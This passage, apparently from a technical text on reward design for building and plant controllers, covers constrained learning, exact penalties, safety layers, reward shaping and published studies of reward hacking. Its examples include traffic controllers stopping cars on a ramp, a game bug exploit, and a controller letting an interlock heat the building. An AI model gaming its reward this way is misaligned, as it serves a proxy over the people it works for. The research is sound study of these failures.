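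Discounting also lets a policy meet the limit by postponing discomfort, because discomfort a week from now adds almost nothing to a discounted total. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, note that a limit on discounted cost may not enforce the same limit on the long-run average. For a plant that runs all year, they propose limiting the average directly and adding the accumulated violation to the state.

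The limit also applies only to the conditions the controller meets in training. A policy that complies on average over ten simulated winters may fail in an unusually cold one. The learner usually breaks the limit many times before λ is large enough to enforce it, which is harmless in a simulator but not in an occupied building.

These gaps matter most when one violation can do permanent damage. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) gives examples from particle accelerators, where a current that changes too quickly can push a superconducting magnet past its limits. The survey presents constrained decision processes as a remedy, but a positive limit on the expected total cost still allows a rare disaster. Setting the limit d to zero rules that out in theory, since costs that are never negative can average zero only if they are zero with probability 1. In practice, there may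 be no policy that satisfies that limit.

### Exact penalties in model predictive control

MPC needs a way to continue when no plan satisfies a limit. Engineers usually add a *slack variable*, which measures how far a plan breaks the limit, and penalise it in the cost function. If the penalty is proportional to the violation and its weight exceeds the shadow price, the best plan is the same as under a strict limit whenever some plan satisfies the limit. Engineers call this an *exact penalty*. *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control* (Kerrigan and Maciejowski, 2000) is the standard reference for its use in MPC.

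A purely quadratic penalty lacks this property, as the example room showed. *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* warns that a very large linear weight may do harm.

In *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026) compared strict and penalised comfort limits in the Smart Buildings Challenge. The controllers used the same model and solver and planned only one five-minute step ahead. The table gives the controllers' challenge scores multiplied by 1,000, where lower is better.

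| Comfort limit in MPC | 30 training scenarios | 48 unseen buildings |
|---|---:|---:|
| Strict | 8.50 | 11.06 |
| Penalty, weight 100,000 | 8.50 | 11.06 |
| Penalty, weight 10,000 | 8.48 | 11.49 |
| Penalty, weight 3,000 | 9.14 | 52.97 |
| Penalty, weight 1,000 | 142.2 | 630.9 |

The penalty weight of 10,000 was slightly better than the strict limit in the training scenarios but 3.9 percent worse on the unseen buildings. It was 11.6 percent worse in Phoenix and no different in Atlanta, Denver or Singapore. The strict limit needed no tuning, whereas a penalty tuned on a few buildings can be below the shadow price elsewhere, because the shadow price varies with building and climate.

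A strict limit is not always the better choice, though. If people value a requirement below its shadow price, the right policy sometimes breaks it. Chen and colleagues estimated that avoiding one unit of comfort loss takes about 0.15 units of energy and carbon in the challenge's score. The score values that unit of comfort at 0.6, four times as much, so full comfort is worth the extra energy and carbon. When they recalculated the scores with a comfort value of 0.006, the controller with a penalty weight of 1,000 did 28 percent better than the one with the strict limit.

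### Strict and weighted comfort in one Brussels house

Liebeskind and colleagues' study separates the effect of the formula from that of the algorithm. The simulated house has a 15 kW heat pump and underfloor heating, but no cooling. For each run, the researchers randomly chose a comfort band around 22.5 °C, extending 0.5 to 3 K either way when people were home and 3 to 10 K when they were out. They also shifted arrival and departure times by up to an hour so the controllers could not memorise one schedule.

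They tried their twelve weights with MPC, SAC and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which learns one action for each situation and explores by adding noise. For the strict version, they gave MPC a weight of 1,000, above the exact-penalty threshold, and gave the learners a discomfort limit of zero, with a Lagrange multiplier capped at 100. They trained each learner five times and reported averages over three two-week test periods outside summer.

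At the lowest weights, the heat pump stayed off. Energy use and comfort changed most between weights of about 0.05 and 0.4, where avoiding a kelvin-hour took only 0.08 to 0.6 kWh for the whole house.

| Controller | Energy (kWh per m²) | Discomfort (kelvin-hours) |
|---|---:|---:|
| MPC, weight 2 | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| MPC, strict | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| SAC, weight 2 | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| SAC, multiplier | 2.81 | 7.5 |
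| SAC, weight 100 | 3.10 | 3.8 |
| DDPG, weight 2 | 2.13 | 14.3 |
| DDPG, multiplier | 2.76 | 12.7 |
| DDPG, weight 100 | 2.83 | 5.2 |

Compared with a weight of 2, the strict version used about 7 percent more energy in MPC, 33 percent more in SAC and 30 percent more in DDPG. Discomfort fell by 33 percent in MPC, 43 percent in SAC and 11 percent in DDPG. DDPG's drop may well be chance, because its discomfort varied by about half its average between training runs.

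The multiplier reached its maximum of 100 in all ten training runs. With a limit of zero, any discomfort raises the multiplier and nothing can lower it. Some discomfort was unavoidable because a run could start outside the comfort band, and in a house without cooling, the controller can only wait for an overheated room to cool. The multiplier therefore ended up as a penalty weight of 100, the cap Liebeskind and colleagues had chosen. Ramirez and colleagues describe a multiplier that keeps growing as a useful warning, since it often means no policy can satisfy the limit.

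A positive limit would have let the multiplier settle, but it would have permitted some avoidable discomfort. Another option is to not count discomfort during the first hours of a run, before the heating can have any effect.

The three algorithms used nearly the same energy at a weight of 2, but with strict comfort, the learners used 20 to 22 percent more energy than MPC and provided less comfort. Even at a weight of 2, MPC used less energy and provided more comfort than both multiplier-based learners. Strict comfort therefore did not require most of the learners' extra energy, though MPC had better forecasts and an estimate of the temperatures inside the walls and floor.

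The best algorithm also depended on the weather, with MPC usually offering better trade-offs in the two cold fortnights and SAC in the mildest one. MPC took about four seconds to choose an action and the learning algorithms about 22 microseconds, but both are fast enough for control decisions made every 15 minutes.

### Enforcing limits outside the learning algorithm

A designer can also let the learner propose any action and have separate software or hardware block the unsafe ones. The simplest version is an *action mask*, which removes forbidden options before the learner chooses. If a compressor must rest for ten minutes between starts, the mask removes "start" from the list until the ten minutes are up. Masks work well when the list of actions is short and a simple rule identifies the forbidden ones.

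A *safety layer* handles continuous settings such as airflow, usually by replacing an unsafe action with the closest safe one. *STEMS* (2025) uses such a layer to keep batteries within their charge limits and a building within its electrical capacity. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility* (2026) uses one to keep a heat pump's actions within agreed grid limits.

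The layer has to check more than the next step. Switching off underfloor heating at 3 a.m. may keep a room within its limits for another hour but make it impossible to reach 21 °C by 7 a.m. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant et al., 2025) therefore defines an action as safe only if some later sequence of actions can keep the plant within its limits from then on. Checking this requires a model of the plant, and the guarantee can fail if the model is inaccurate.

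Correcting actions also makes learning harder. Suppose the minimum airflow is 30 percent. Requests for 0, 10 and 25 percent all become 30 percent and earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't reflect that 25 was nearly right. Markgraf and colleagues call this *action aliasing*. A common remedy is a small penalty proportional to the size of the correction. Without one, the policy may keep requesting unsafe actions and work properly only while the safety layer is running.

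Chen and colleagues used PPO to compare a safety layer with a fixed penalty and a penalty set by a Lagrange multiplier. Early in training, the learner with the safety layer had about 1/150 of the comfort loss of the others. After 1.2 million steps, the learner with the Lagrange multiplier had caught up with it on the overall score. After 3 million, its loss was 0.028, compared with 0.047 for the fixed penalty and 0.057 for the safety layer. Energy use and emissions had also risen with the safety layer. The researchers did not find the cause, but they suggest that the algorithm credited the proposed action when the building had carried out the corrected one.

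Each of these late results comes from only two training runs. In both runs with a multiplier, it kept growing, reaching 61 and 50, because discomfort fell below the limit only when the simulated building was almost empty. On the challenge's hidden buildings, the best of three PPO controllers had a loss about three times that of MPC with a strict limit.

An *interlock* is a separate device or simple rule that overrides the controller, such as a thermostat that opens the heating valve whenever a room falls below 5 °C. It works even if the neural network crashes, and it would have protected Shieh and Fu's frozen office. But an interlock acts late and crudely, and a controller may learn to rely on it. If the reward leaves out the cost of the interlock's heating, the controller gets the most reward by letting the interlock do the heating. The reward should include that cost, and the operator should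 see how often the interlock acts.

### When a limit cannot be met

Strict limits can make a control problem impossible to solve. During one of Shi and Jones's field trials, an occupant opened a window and the temperature dropped before any controller could have prevented it. *Robust stability properties of soft constrained MPC* says that strict limits on a plant's state can be infeasible or overly cautious when there are disturbances. When no action meets the limits, the software needs a rule for choosing the least bad one. Chen and colleagues first minimise the violation and then the cost, which works for a single requirement.

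A designer who sets several limits must also decide which to relax when they conflict. On a very cold day, a building may be unable to supply the minimum fresh air, keep every room at 20 °C and stay below its electrical capacity all at once, which leaves no permitted action. A sensible order is to protect the electrical equipment first, then the fresh air, and to let the temperature fall. This choice needs particular care in a plant with many limits, such as the live cooling plant in a later section, which had 83.

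Over-caution is harder to notice because nothing visibly fails. Engineers add a margin for sensor error, another for forecast error and perhaps a third for model error, and together these margins make the plant less efficient every hour it runs.

In an ordinary office, strict limits make sense for electrical capacity, minimum ventilation and frost protection, with interlocks where a failure could injure someone or burst a pipe. Thermal comfort suits a kelvin-hour budget with a minimum temperature for every room. Energy use and compressor starts can remain penalties, because an owner can reasonably accept more of one to reduce the other.

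## How a well-optimised reward produces unwanted behaviour

Limits and penalties protect only what the designer thought to measure. A controller can respect every limit, earn a high return and still behave in ways nobody wanted, even if the training software works correctly. Where the proxy reward and the true objective disagree, training favours whatever earns more reward, so improving the optimiser can make the controller's behaviour worse.

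### Five kinds of fault

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) uses the example of a traffic authority to illustrate three kinds of fault in a reward. The authority wants short journeys and little acceleration, because acceleration burns fuel. If acceleration has too little weight, the reward contains the right goals but the cars burn too much fuel to save a few seconds. If the authority rewards average speed instead of short travel times, it has the right goal but the wrong measure. If it monitors speed only on highways because covering every road would be too expensive, a controller can raise the reward by pushing congestion onto local streets.

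A measure can cover too few hours as well as too few roads. The Smart Buildings Challenge score covered too few hours, which let Shieh and Fu's office freeze while it was empty.

A reward can also leave out a goal, as the same challenge did with air quality. Pan and colleagues group omissions with wrong measures, but separating them is useful because an omitted goal may need a new sensor as well as a new formula. Trying other weights helps to find the fault. If no weights on the existing terms give acceptable behaviour, the fault is in what the reward measures or, as with policy B earlier, in the weighted sum itself.

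The remaining fault is a misleading hint. Designers often hint at the goal by rewarding behaviour that should lead to it. This can speed up training, but it can also give the controller something other than the goal to optimise.

### Hints that change the goal

*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides (Klassen, 2016), describes a well-known failure of *reward shaping* in a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm. A simulated bicycle received a bonus for moving towards its destination but no penalty for moving away. It learned to ride in circles, collecting the bonus on one half of each lap.

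Suppose a room starts at 18 °C with a target of 20 °C, and its heating controller earns one point for each kelvin of warming towards the target but loses none when the room cools. The controller could then earn more by letting the room cool and warming it again than by keeping it warm.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of hint that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which is higher for more promising states. The hint for moving from state s to state s′ is

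F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. When the hints are discounted and added up over T steps, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the ends remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

As the run gets longer, the first term shrinks towards zero, leaving a total of −Φ(s₀). This total depends only on where the run started, so the hint adds the same amount to every policy's return and does not change which policy is best.

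The room's potential is minus the distance of its temperature from 20 °C, so it starts at −2. The table shows the total discounted hint over an infinite run if the temperature can change by one kelvin per step and γ is 0.99.

| What the room does | One-sided bonus | Potential-based hint |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stays at 18 °C | 0 | 2 |
| Warms to 20 °C and stays there | 1.99 | 2 |
| Keeps warming to 20 °C and cooling to 18 °C | 50.5 | 2 |

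The room that stays at 18 °C gains its 2 points at 0.02 per step, while the other rooms reach the same total sooner. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that single steps around a cycle can still give a positive shaping reward, although no complete cycle gives a net gain. It also gives the conditions for the guarantee. The potential must be bounded and, if a run can end early, designers usually set the potential to zero at every state that ends it.

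Ng and colleagues also showed that no other hint based on the change from one state to the next is guaranteed to preserve the best policy in every environment.

The guarantee does not cover what happens during training. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents to cross a small grid with a wall or a line of lava in the way. When the agents received a bonus for getting closer to the goal but no penalty for moving away, none of 20 runs learned the task. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares was worth about 2 points in the long run, roughly as much as walking to the goal.

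A potential based on the straight-line distance to the goal did not speed up learning in the lava task, and more than twice as many agents died in the lava early in training. Entering the lava ended the run, which raised the potential from a negative number to zero. Halfway to the goal, this gave an immediate extra reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal gave about 0.12. Dying brought no advantage over a whole run, but an untrained agent responds to immediate rewards long before it has learned the long-run ones. A building simulator that ends the run when a chiller trips could cause the same problem. A potential based on the shortest walkable path did speed up learning, so the choice of potential matters even when the guarantee holds.

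Many hints in use don't have this form. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that its rewards, written by a language model, have no such guarantee. Bonuses given at every step are a particular problem because they can make it worthwhile to delay finishing a task. A one-time bonus for a milestone can't accumulate, but it can still change which policy is best. Even a correct potential preserves the best policy only for the original reward, so if that reward leaves out frozen pipes, adding the potential won't correct the omission.

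### Why omitted goals tend to get worse

A controller often worsens things that its reward doesn't mention. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) explains why.

In their model, people care about several quantities and always want more of each. The quantities depend on the same limited resources, so beyond some point, increasing one means reducing another. Each quantity has a minimum. The proxy reward rises with some of the quantities and doesn't depend on the rest.

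If optimisation settles on a final state, every quantity the reward ignores must be at its minimum there. Otherwise the optimiser could reduce one of them slightly, use the freed resources to increase a rewarded quantity, and get a higher reward.

Their example is a video site that values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of these four amounts, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The reward counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose the site starts with 3 units each of revenue and engagement and 6.4 units each of diversity and well-being.

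| Stage | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Reward | Total value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | 3 each | 6.4 each | 6 | 18.8 |
| Partway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| Fully optimised | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the reward and the total value rise together, so a test halfway through would suggest that the reward works well. The reward then keeps rising while the total value falls below where it started.

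Driving an ignored quantity to its minimum isn't always harmful. If a damper can't close below a safe opening, a controller that ignores air quality can do only limited damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore prove a second result about when harm is certain. It needs two conditions:

- No quantity can rise or fall without limit while the resources suffice and the total value stays acceptable. This holds, for example, if the quantities contribute separately to the total value and to resource use, and each extra unit adds less and less value for the resources it takes.
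- At least one ignored quantity can fall far enough to cause serious harm.

Under the theorem's conditions, any proxy that omits a quantity eventually leads to a bad outcome, however the designer chooses the other terms. The theorem doesn't establish how soon this happens, and a real controller may stop improving long before then.

The assumption that goals compete matters most for buildings. Ventilation competes with energy savings, but if every kilowatt-hour causes the same emissions, saving energy also cuts carbon, so a designer can omit carbon from the reward without harm.

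Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. One is to forbid the optimiser from changing quantities the reward ignores, so that every gain in the reward is a real gain. This is difficult when nobody has a full list of those quantities. The other is for people to revise the reward regularly, each time including the quantities that currently matter most. This works if the optimiser changes the world slowly relative to how often the reward is revised, and doesn't waste resources. For a building, it would mean checking complaints, air quality and equipment every few weeks and adding a term for whatever has deteriorated.

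### How close a proxy must be to be safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when improving the proxy can never make the true result worse. They call two rewards *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If J₁ is the proxy, switching from π to π′ raises it while lowering the true return. If no such pair exists, the rewards are *unhackable*.

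When the controller may choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. A useful proxy must therefore rank every policy exactly as the true reward does. The same requirement holds even among only those policies that are close to the best, or only those that rarely act at random.

A policy's return is a sum over situations and actions, with each reward multiplied by how often the policy takes that action in that situation. Each reward function therefore defines a direction of improvement in the space of these frequencies. If two reward functions have different directions, some small change in the frequencies increases the return under one and reduces it under the other. Randomised policies make such small changes possible.

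Even a slightly wrong price for comfort makes a reward hackable. Suppose avoiding a kelvin-hour of discomfort is worth €1.50 to the occupants but the reward values it at €1.60. A policy that spends an extra €1.55 to avoid one kelvin-hour raises the proxy by 5 cents and lowers the true value by 5 cents. Nobody would notice so small a loss, but the definition of hackability covers only whether a conflict exists, not how large it is or whether training would produce a policy that exploits it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked.

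Restricting the choice of policies helps, because for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, some proxy is unhackable without matching the true ranking exactly. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that decides which of three rooms to clean, each worth 1 point. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is safe because it never ranks a worse choice above a better one, but counting only the attic is unsafe because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

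Ignoring differences in value can be safe too. If the true values of the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that gives each room 1 point is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, that proxy fails, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, although they are worth only 2.5. A building owner could use this result by letting the software choose among a dozen tested schedules and checking the proxy's ranking of them directly. The owner would give up some savings, but people could complete the comparison.

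### Nine proxies in four simulations

According to Skalse and colleagues, Pan and colleagues published the first peer-reviewed work focused specifically on reward hacking. Pan's team wrote a "true" reward for each of four simulated tasks, trained controllers on altered versions of that reward, and scored them with the true one. They mainly wanted to know what happens as controllers become more capable, so they varied the size of the neural networks by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand, depending on the task.

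| Simulation | Difference between proxy and true reward | True reward fell with larger networks? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too little weight on acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Too little weight on lane changes | Yes, sharply |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of travel time | Yes, sharply |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes, sharply |
| COVID-19 policy | Too little weight on health | No |
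| COVID-19 policy | Political cost omitted | Yes, sharply |
| River Raid, a video game | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
| River Raid | Added penalty for shooting | No |
| Insulin dosing | Health risk instead of cost | Yes, gradually |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those, it fell sharply once the network passed a certain size, and the controller's behaviour changed at the same point. Pan and colleagues call this a *phase transition*. Good results with smaller networks therefore don't guarantee a good result with a larger one.

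The traffic task with a merge shows the change most clearly. Simulated human drivers fill a highway, and the controller sets the acceleration of a few automated cars, including some that must merge from a ramp. The proxy rewards average speed. With a small neural network, the automated cars merged and slowed the highway traffic slightly. With a large one, they stopped on the ramp and never merged. As in the earlier example of ten cars and a closed gate, average speed rose because the many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, but average travel time also rose because the people on the ramp were stuck.

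The unwanted behaviour did not require a large network by today's standards. In the merging task, a network with a single hidden layer of four units behaved acceptably, and the problems began with larger ones. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) repeated the task in *Correlated Proxies*, using minus the total travel time as the true reward. By that measure, the controller trained on speed scored about 25 times worse than one that imitated human driving.

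In the COVID-19 task, the controller sees test results for a population modelled on Austin, Texas, and decides each day whether to tighten, keep or relax restrictions, which have five levels. The proxy reward counts health and the economy, while the true reward also includes a political penalty. The larger network imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because strict rules are unpopular when there are few visible signs of infection. But the policy did well on the other two goals, and a health official might reasonably prefer it. Whether it is worse overall depends on the weight of the political penalty.

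In the insulin task, the true reward depends even more on whose goals count. The controller doses a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes every five minutes, and the proxy measures the risk of dangerous blood sugar levels. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues took the view of a patient with little money, for whom the true reward is the expected cost of treatment. They priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, and found that the safer treatment cost more overall.

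At those prices, one visit costs about as much as 4,200 units. A treatment that uses ten extra units a day saves money only if it prevents at least one visit every 14 months. This calculation leaves out any benefit of avoiding an emergency beyond the hospital bill, so many patients and doctors would choose the treatment that Pan and colleagues count as a failure.

Laidlaw and colleagues used the same simulator but reversed the roles, so that the true reward is the patient's health and the proxy favours cheap insulin. Training on that proxy made the health score about eight times worse than the starting controller's, which few people would dispute is a failure. The two papers treat opposite outcomes as harmful, so anyone citing the insulin result needs to check which version it refers to.

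### Other ways of making a controller more capable

Pan and colleagues also varied three measures of capability other than network size. In the traffic task, they rounded the controller's chosen accelerations to coarser or finer steps. Finer steps left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In the COVID-19 task, testing more people gave the controller better information, and the true reward fell slightly while the proxy showed no clear change.

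They also trained a River Raid controller for longer on the proxy that gives too little weight to smooth movement. The true reward rose at first and then fell. This case counts as harmless in the comparison of network sizes, so the total of five failures in nine depends on whether they vary network size or training length.

The other River Raid proxy rewards staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward is the game score. More capable controllers shot less but survived longer, and surviving longer also earned points, so the two rewards rose together. The larger networks generally did well, but a few controllers exploited a loophole in the proxy by using a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game went on.

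### Why a good correlation offers little protection

Most of the proxies in these experiments were positively correlated with the true rewards, including some that led to reward hacking. Pan and colleagues calculated each correlation over 30 runs of a controller, once early in training and once when the proxy reward was highest. The correlation was lower for the trained controllers but usually still high. The only negative correlation was for speed and travel time in the merging task.

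Laidlaw and colleagues nevertheless found a clear positive correlation for that same pair when the automated cars drove as people do. Faster traffic normally means shorter journeys, and human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely. Training on speed led the cars to do this, which reversed the relationship. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking in terms of this kind of breakdown in correlation, and a later section discusses their definition.

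The correlation is still somewhat informative. In Pan and colleagues' tests, pairs with a very high correlation showed no reward hacking, and pairs with a negative one showed the most. But a designer who checks a proxy against a year of building data learns only how well it works under the existing controller.

### How a cautious flood measure left Hanoi exposed

The best evidence from a real planning problem is *Rival framings* (Quinn, Reed and colleagues, 2017), which optimised the operation of the four largest reservoirs in Vietnam's Red River basin. Keeping the reservoirs full generates more electricity but leaves less room to hold back monsoon floods before they reach Hanoi, where the dikes are 13.4 metres high. Farmers also need water in the dry season.

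The original flood measure was meant to be very cautious. It penalised each day's water level in Hanoi using a function based on alarm levels from local stakeholders. The penalty rose slowly between 6 and 11.25 metres and then very steeply, following a fourth-degree polynomial. The software simulated 50 sequences of 20 years, averaged the daily penalty over each sequence, and minimised the worst of the 50 averages.

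Several of the resulting policies failed to protect Hanoi from a 100-year flood, a water level with a 1 percent chance of being exceeded in any year. The same policies did well on electricity generation by every measure in the study. A worst-case measure with a steep flood penalty had ended up favouring hydropower.

Averaging over 20 years caused much of the problem, because many dry years can offset one disastrous year. If a flood adds 100 penalty points in one year and the other 19 years add none, the average is 5. A policy with small floods that add 6 points every year scores worse, even though the dikes always hold. Choosing the worst of 50 such averages doesn't help, because each one already spreads its worst year over 20. The period was too long here, unlike in the frozen office, where the score covered too few hours.

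The steep penalty also let a single extreme day dominate the result, so the measure depended heavily on which floods happened to be in the 50 sequences. When Quinn and colleagues tested the policies on 100 times as many sequences, nearly all the flood scores were worse and the policies' ranking changed. More simulations would reduce this noise, but the averages would still hide bad years.

One of the compromise policies kept the large Hoa Binh reservoir high to generate electricity and relied on the much smaller Thac Ba reservoir for flood protection. In a wet year, the large reservoirs filled up and had to release water towards Hanoi while the smaller ones still had room.

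Quinn and colleagues then simulated 1,000 separate years, took the highest water level in each, and minimised the level exceeded in only 1 percent of years, while requiring it to stay below the top of the dikes. The new measure is the height of the water above 11.25 metres, with no steep penalty. The resulting policies protected Hanoi from the 100-year flood in the larger test as well and had low flood damage by the original measure, but they produced less hydropower.

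Averaging the other goals affected flood safety too. In another version, Quinn and colleagues kept the new flood measure and its limit but optimised electricity and water supply on average. The flood levels of those policies got worse on new river flows, which didn't happen systematically when every goal used the 1 percent measure. The study used no weights, because the software searched for a whole set of trade-offs, and weighting the goals afterwards could not have repaired a set of policies built on the wrong flood measure.

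### Were the proxies built to fail?

Pan and colleagues knew how each proxy differed from the true reward before training, so five failures in nine is weak evidence of how often real rewards fail. They also chose the true rewards, and the insulin case shows how much that choice can affect whether a proxy counts as a failure.

Four of the nine proxies caused no harm as the networks grew, so the experiments did not test only damaging ones. The harmful proxies were also plausible, since average speed is a natural measure of traffic flow and a planner could easily forget political cost. The experiments are good evidence that small, reasonable-looking errors can produce bad behaviour, and that the behaviour can change suddenly as the controller improves.

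The Red River study is a more direct answer to the objection because nobody designed its flood measure to fail. Vietnam's committee for flood and storm control suggested the penalty function, and the agriculture ministry wanted cautious policies. The score in the Smart Buildings Challenge was also a serious attempt to measure good building control. These are still individual cases, and researchers are more likely to write about a surprising failure than about a reward that worked.

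The reservoir policies looked acceptable when the researchers judged them by the measures used to create them. They discovered the risk to Hanoi only when they calculated how high the water would rise in a 100-year flood, which the original reward did not include.

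## What has happened in cooling plants and road vehicles

The failures in the previous section all happened in simulations. Few teams have let a learned controller run a real plant and then published what went wrong. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives an unusually detailed account of trials that DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane ran at two sites.

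### A cooling plant with energy as its only reward

One site was a chiller plant serving several buildings on a university campus, and the other was a building with a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. A chiller plant cools water and pumps it to the spaces that need cooling, while cooling towers release the heat outdoors. Every five minutes, the controller read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures, flow rates and the number of pumps running.

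The reward was the negative of the plant's energy use over those five minutes. A set of 59 limits on the settings and 24 on sensor readings covered comfort, equipment protection and everything else.

The team avoided penalties because they found it very hard to get penalty values from the people involved. A facility manager can say whether a situation is acceptable, but has probably never decided how many kilowatt-hours it is worth using to keep a pipe half a degree cooler. A weighted reward would have needed a value like that for each of the 24 sensor limits. The team also couldn't guarantee that readings would stay within the limits, because weather and demand affect the readings too, but the managers could tolerate small violations.

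Whoever sets a limit still has to trade energy against comfort. If the supply water may not exceed 45 °F (7.2 °C), the controller can't save energy by making it warmer, so choosing 45 instead of 46 gives up some energy savings. The advantage of a limit is that a manager can understand and check a water temperature.

### Filtering out unsafe actions

At each step, the software generated up to 100,000 permitted combinations of settings. Ten neural networks then predicted each combination's average power use over the next 15 minutes, and the highest or lowest value of each sensor reading that had a limit. The networks had the same design but different starting values, so they tended to disagree where they had little data. The controller used the standard deviation of their predictions as a safety margin.

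Suppose the supply water may not exceed 7.0 °C and three combinations are available:

| Combination | Predicted water temperature plus margin | Predicted power plus margin | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| A | 6.9 + 0.2 = 7.1 °C | 300 + 5 = 305 kW | Discarded |
| B | 6.6 + 0.2 = 6.8 °C | 310 + 25 = 335 kW | Allowed |
| C | 6.5 + 0.1 = 6.6 °C | 320 + 5 = 325 kW | Chosen |

A uses the least power but might break the limit. B has a lower predicted power than C, but the prediction is less certain. The controller normally avoided uncertain options, but in 5 percent of steps it favoured them to collect more varied data. Those options also had to pass the filter.

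Control returned to the plant's existing rule-based controller, called the Sequence of Operations, if no combination passed or if a violation exceeded the tolerated amount. Staff at DeepMind or Trane could also switch the learned controller off at any time. After it was switched off, someone at Trane had to turn it back on by hand.

Looking 15 minutes ahead was not enough to decide when to stop a chiller. A chiller could not switch on or off more than once every two hours, so the decision depended on whether the others could cope for that long. Luo and colleagues wrote separate rules for the number of chillers and left the other settings to the networks. These hand-written rules protected the plant against frequent chiller starts, and the reward had no wear term.

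### Savings of 9 and 13 percent

The learned controller and the existing one ran the plant on alternate days. The team discarded data from the first two hours after each switch, when the previous controller's actions still affected the plant. They compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. Matching loads matters because a controller could otherwise appear efficient by delivering less cooling.

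In three-month trials, the learned controller used about 9 percent less energy than the existing controllers at one site and 13 percent less at the other. Savings in an average plant might be larger, because engineers had tuned the existing controllers while preparing the sites, making them better than usual. But the savings were smaller in hot weather and at high loads, when the equipment runs near its maximum and the controller has fewer options. A year with a long, hot summer could give a lower percentage.

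Some of the savings came from running the cooling towers harder. This used more electricity in the towers but produced colder water for the chillers, which then needed less power. The learned controller adjusted that water temperature, which the existing rules had kept fixed.

Luo and colleagues report that occupants were as comfortable as before, but they infer this from compliance with the managers' limits. The reward also left out electricity used outside the chiller plant. Warmer supply water reduces the chillers' work, but fans elsewhere in the building may have to use more electricity to move enough air for the same cooling.

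*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the trials as evidence for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling but describes them as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. That seems right. The daily alternation makes the comparison with the existing controllers fairly convincing, but three months is too short to show what happens as equipment ages or the original engineers leave.

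### Limits that left no permitted action

The list of limits caused trouble because facility managers, who knew their plants well, had never needed to write down everything a controller must not do. Some limits depended on values managers had chosen, and one combined seven measurements and chosen values in nested minimums and maximums.

At some steps, the filter rejected every combination. The engineers traced this to limits that conflicted with one another, then worked with Trane to find out which ones the plant needed. They found other excessive limits by comparing the two controllers' decisions. Several times, the existing controller had taken an energy-saving action that the limits prevented the learned controller from taking.

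The existing controller also broke some of the sensor limits, and the two controllers complied at similar rates overall. Some limits were too tight. Anyone writing a similar list can check it against a trusted controller. If that controller regularly breaks a limit without causing harm, the limit may be wrong, or the controller may have a fault nobody has noticed, so someone who knows the plant has to judge.

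### A model that ignored its own actions

Another, less obvious problem was that the networks' predictions hardly changed when the engineers changed the proposed settings, even though the networks predicted energy use well on past data. A controller that chooses settings by comparing predictions can't work with such a model.

The cause was the training data. The existing controller followed fixed rules, so many settings had stayed the same throughout the record. A network could therefore ignore the settings, predict energy use from the weather and the cooling load alone, and still score well on the usual measure of prediction error.

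The team caught the problem by testing the model's *sensitivity*, how much a prediction changes when one input changes. They worked out a few dozen expected relationships from expert knowledge and plant data. For example, running two chillers uses more energy than running one at a load of about 200 tons of cooling (roughly 700 kW), but less at 800 tons. To test this relationship, they changed only the number of chillers in a recorded situation and compared the change in predicted energy with the expected change.

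As the number of tests grew, Luo and colleagues combined them into one score, the average error in the predicted changes after scaling each relationship to a comparable size. It became the main criterion for deciding whether to install a new model.

The team fixed the model mainly by giving it fewer inputs. They kept 50 of the 176 available measurements and gave each group of predictions only the inputs that mattered for it. Some models then had larger ordinary prediction errors but responded more correctly to changes in the settings, and the team accepted that trade-off.

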